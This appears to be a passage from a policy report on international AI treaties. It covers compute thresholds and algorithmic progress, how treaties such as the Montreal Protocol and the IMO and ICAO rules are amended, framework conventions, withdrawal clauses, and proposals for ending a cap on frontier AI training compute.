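The threefold rate is an assumption, though it is close to a published estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so a hundredfold fall would take from just under three years to nearly eight. The data stop in 2023 and measure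 how well models predict text, which is an imperfect guide to dangerous capabilities.

A threshold also becomes too low as developers use more computing power for training, because fairly ordinary models then cross a line that once marked the frontier. By mid-2025, more than 30 models had crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Legislators may therefore want to lower a threshold to cover efficient models while also wanting to raise it to exempt ordinary ones.

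*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties with thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, choosing the lowest threshold over the highest would delay the rule's obsolescence by about eight years, but would cover many harmless models in the meantime. Most proposals therefore include regular reviews. One would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold, and another suggests revising it every couple of months, though no treaty body revises its rules that quickly.

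### Changing a rule without a new treaty

| Device | Who decides | Time to take effect | Can a state refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol to a framework convention | States that negotiate and ratify it | From 4 months (ozone) to 22 years (climate) after the convention does | Yes, by not ratifying |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | All parties, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails | Six months after official notice | Only by leaving the protocol |
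| Shipping amendment | Committee of the UN shipping agency | Usually 18 to 24 months | Yes, by objecting in time |
| Aviation standard | Two-thirds of a 36-state council | About four months; states apply it some four months later | Yes, by declaring a difference |
| EU compute threshold | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it | No |

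**Protocols** are the slowest way to revise binding rules. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN climate convention did, and the first protocol to the biodiversity convention took ten. The shorter gap for the ozone treaties makes that process look faster than it was, because the parent convention was slow to take effect, but negotiators still finished both texts within three years.

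**The Montreal Protocol** has a quicker method for tightening limits on chemicals it already covers. Under the text in UNEP's *Article 2*, the secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, as long as they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). If the computation needed for a given AI capability fell threefold each year, it would roughly halve in those eight months.

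Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties agreed in 2016 to cover hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022. An AI treaty could make the same distinction, letting the parties lower a training threshold by vote but requiring ratification for a new kind of limit, such as one on the computation a model uses after training.

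**Shipping rules** can change unless enough governments object. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) used to wait for two-thirds of governments to accept each amendment, and none of its amendments to the 1960 safety convention between 1966 and 1973 got enough acceptances. IMO's *Conventions* describes the replacement, tacit acceptance. Under the 1974 safety convention, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of governments object, or the governments objecting have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. A typical clause, reproduced in *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, exempts governments that reject an amendment, but their ships may still have to meet the rule in foreign ports.

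If an AI treaty weighted countries' say over amendments by their computing power, as shipping treaties do by tonnage, the US could block any change alone, since it has about three-quarters of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers. That might persuade the US to join, but it would make the amendment procedure useless whenever the US disagreed.

Tacit acceptance also speeds up only the steps after adoption. In April 2025, the IMO approved a draft scheme to price greenhouse gas emissions from ships. That October, the US and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring states to accept the scheme explicitly, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Some governments also thought a carbon price went beyond the scope of the pollution treaty, the shipowners' association BIMCO (2025) reported. The meeting voted 57 to 49 to postpone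 adoption for a year, with 29 states abstaining or absent, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

In December 2026 the IMO again held no vote. Its secretary-general argued that forcing a decision could complicate later work on verification and certification, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026). Governments will negotiate a new text in April, with entry into force now planned for 2029. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) notes that the outline leaves the new emissions targets blank.

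Lowering a compute threshold would decide which companies face regulation, even though it would look like a technical adjustment. Opponents could fight the change before any period for objections began, as opponents of the carbon price did.

States may depart from international **aviation standards** if they do so openly. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and it takes effect unless a majority of all member states disapprove. A majority has never done so, according to *ICAO Amendment Process*, an undated guide. A state that keeps a different rule after an amendment must notify the council within 60 days, under Article 38 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, printed by the United Nations (1948). The council then tells every other state. Differing can limit where aircraft fly, because one whose certificate records a shortfall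 may fly abroad only with the permission of the countries it enters.

This method would suit AI thresholds well. A government could keep a higher threshold, but everyone would know within two months, and other countries could refuse models that had escaped review. The method would do little about models that developers never sell abroad. It is also slower than the table suggests, because ICAO typically needs about two years to get from a first proposal to an adopted standard. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, it would drop to a ninth in that time.

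The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers the Act grants. The European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold applies in all 27 countries. A government that opposes the change needs a qualified majority in the Council to block it. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

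Scholefield and colleagues list two American precedents for letting officials revise a threshold: President Biden's executive order, which has been revoked, and SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

### Carrying a change into national law

A legislature can arrange in advance for national law to change when states tighten an international rule. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out of a chemical if the parties to the Montreal Protocol speed up theirs. British ministers can write shipping regulations that refer to an international rule as amended from time to time, so that each amendment changes British law without a new vote.

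The drawback is that a meeting abroad can then change what a company must do at home. American judges have been wary of this. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision that the Montreal Protocol's parties had taken after the US ratified it, and warned that treating such decisions as law would raise serious constitutional problems. An explicit instruction from Congress is safer. Congress could require an agency to propose, within 90 days and after the usual public consultation, any compute threshold agreed under a treaty.

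### A framework convention for AI

Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention, which Singapore has proposed, may be the most workable form for a global AI treaty. They argue mainly that without a common treaty, the US and its allies might agree on one set of rules on model safety, while a coalition led by China agreed on another that gave more weight to sharing AI's benefits. A broad first text could bring both groups into one system because its initial duties would be vague enough for everyone to sign.

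The second argument is about timing. Regulators know little about a new technology's effects while it is still easy to control, and by the time they know more, it is hard to change. Villalobos and Maas fear that a detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in poor rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are so hard to amend. Protocols would let governments wait for better evidence.

Villalobos and Maas report the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's objection that governments usually choose a framework because they cannot agree on anything firmer, and that the same disagreement makes the protocols slow and difficult to negotiate. Some states may ratify the vague framework and then refuse every protocol. Villalobos and Maas add that a framework could make regulation seem comprehensive when it is not, and crowd out better solutions.

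They therefore propose a hybrid. The first text would contain detailed duties wherever states already agree, and a basic verification system that the conference of the parties could develop without a protocol. It would also list the protocols that governments must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to markets or to AI's benefits depend on compliance.

The hybrid addresses only part of Matz-Lück's objection. Governments can keep a promise to negotiate without ever reaching agreement, as the nuclear powers have done since accepting a duty to negotiate on disarmament in 1970. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, one of the hybrid treaties that Villalobos and Maas cite, regulated shipments in detail but left liability for later. Governments adopted the liability protocol in 1999, but over the next 25 years too few ratified it for it to enter into force.

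States also agree on less about AI than the proposal assumes. UN members have endorsed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but that phrase doesn't specify a limit that could be written into a binding rule. Villalobos and Maas suggest prohibiting highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning, but developers now sell agents designed to carry out long tasks. More modest duties, such as passing a national law and reporting incidents, would at least bind states while the harder protocols were stalled.

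### Leaving a treaty

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty as its text allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the text has no exit clause, a state normally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. An unforeseen change of circumstances justifies leaving only if it removes an essential basis of the state's consent and radically transforms its remaining duties. Most governments prefer not to rely on that argument, so they negotiate an exit clause.

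A notice period gives the other parties time to respond and the departing government time to change its mind. The Paris Agreement bars a party from giving notice for three years after it joins, and the exit takes effect a year later. President Trump announced the first American withdrawal in June 2017 but could not give formal notice until 4 November 2019, so the US left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. The US rejoined under President Biden 107 days later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The three-year bar had expired by then, so the US left after the one-year notice period.

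The clause delayed the first US exit by more than three years and the second by only one. During both periods the US was still formally a party while its government worked against the agreement's aims. Because a president had joined without a Senate vote, later presidents could easily rejoin and leave again. Congress can make leaving harder. In 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress, though no court has tested that law.

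Leaving a treaty does not repeal the statutes a country passed to implement it. Conversely, a British government that repealed the Climate Change Act would still have duties under the Paris Agreement. A country with both a treaty duty and a statute on frontier AI would have to undo them separately, usually through different procedures.

Some treaties expire automatically. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An expiry date makes a treaty easier to sign, but it also lets a government end the limits by doing nothing.

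### Ending a limit on frontier AI

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how states should end or loosen a cap on the computation used to train AI. Finke imagines a treaty between NATO's members and China, with some capable states outside it and no technical means for one party to shut down another's chips. None of the eight treaty regimes Finke surveyed defines when its restrictions have achieved their purpose and can end. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early.

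Finke judges possible conditions for loosening the cap by how accurately they track risk, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness scores highest on accuracy, but nobody can yet define how much progress is enough. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it tracks risk poorly.

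The recommendation combines the two. The cap would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

The best feature of this design is that Finke would impose the limit first and debate relaxing it afterwards, so a stalemate would keep the restriction in place, at least until the five years ran out. The ozone convention, by contrast, began with research and left the limits for later.

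The expiry date undermines that advantage, because a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the final period preparing to expand, but still recommends a fixed term.

A fixed end also weakens the threat of suspending the treaty. Take the deep treaty in the earlier payoff example, where a cheat gains an extra 20 in the year before discovery and then loses 10 for each year of suspension. If *T* years remain when the cheating starts, the threat works only when:

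10 × (T − 1) > 20, so T > 3

A state would therefore gain from cheating in the last three years of a five-year treaty. If there were a 50% chance of a two-year extension, which a state would lose by cheating, it would still gain from cheating in the last two years.

The cap would also become less restrictive over time, even if the number stayed the same. Finke accepts that algorithms would keep improving under the cap, but the recommendation covers only how to relax it. If the computation needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, after five years developers could do the equivalent of 3⁵ = 243 times as much computation within the same limit. The treaty would need a procedure for lowering the cap, like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, long before it needed one for raising it.

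Finke bases the four months' notice on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that parties could leave the treaty and stay ahead if an outsider began building one. But the outsider would also have to train a model. If training took another three months, a party could give six months' notice and still leave the treaty before the outsider finished. The extra two months would help the remaining parties, who might otherwise have little time to negotiate or prepare before a state with large existing data centres exceeded the cap.

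Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a poor precedent for a ban on leaving, because any party could end it after about 14 years with two years' notice, and Japan did so at the first opportunity.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a better model for what happens when a treaty's term ends. It required a conference after 25 years where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for further fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty could require such a conference after five years, so that a government opposed to the cap could not end it for everyone by withholding agreement. The US or China could still leave, but it would have to give notice and publicly explain why.
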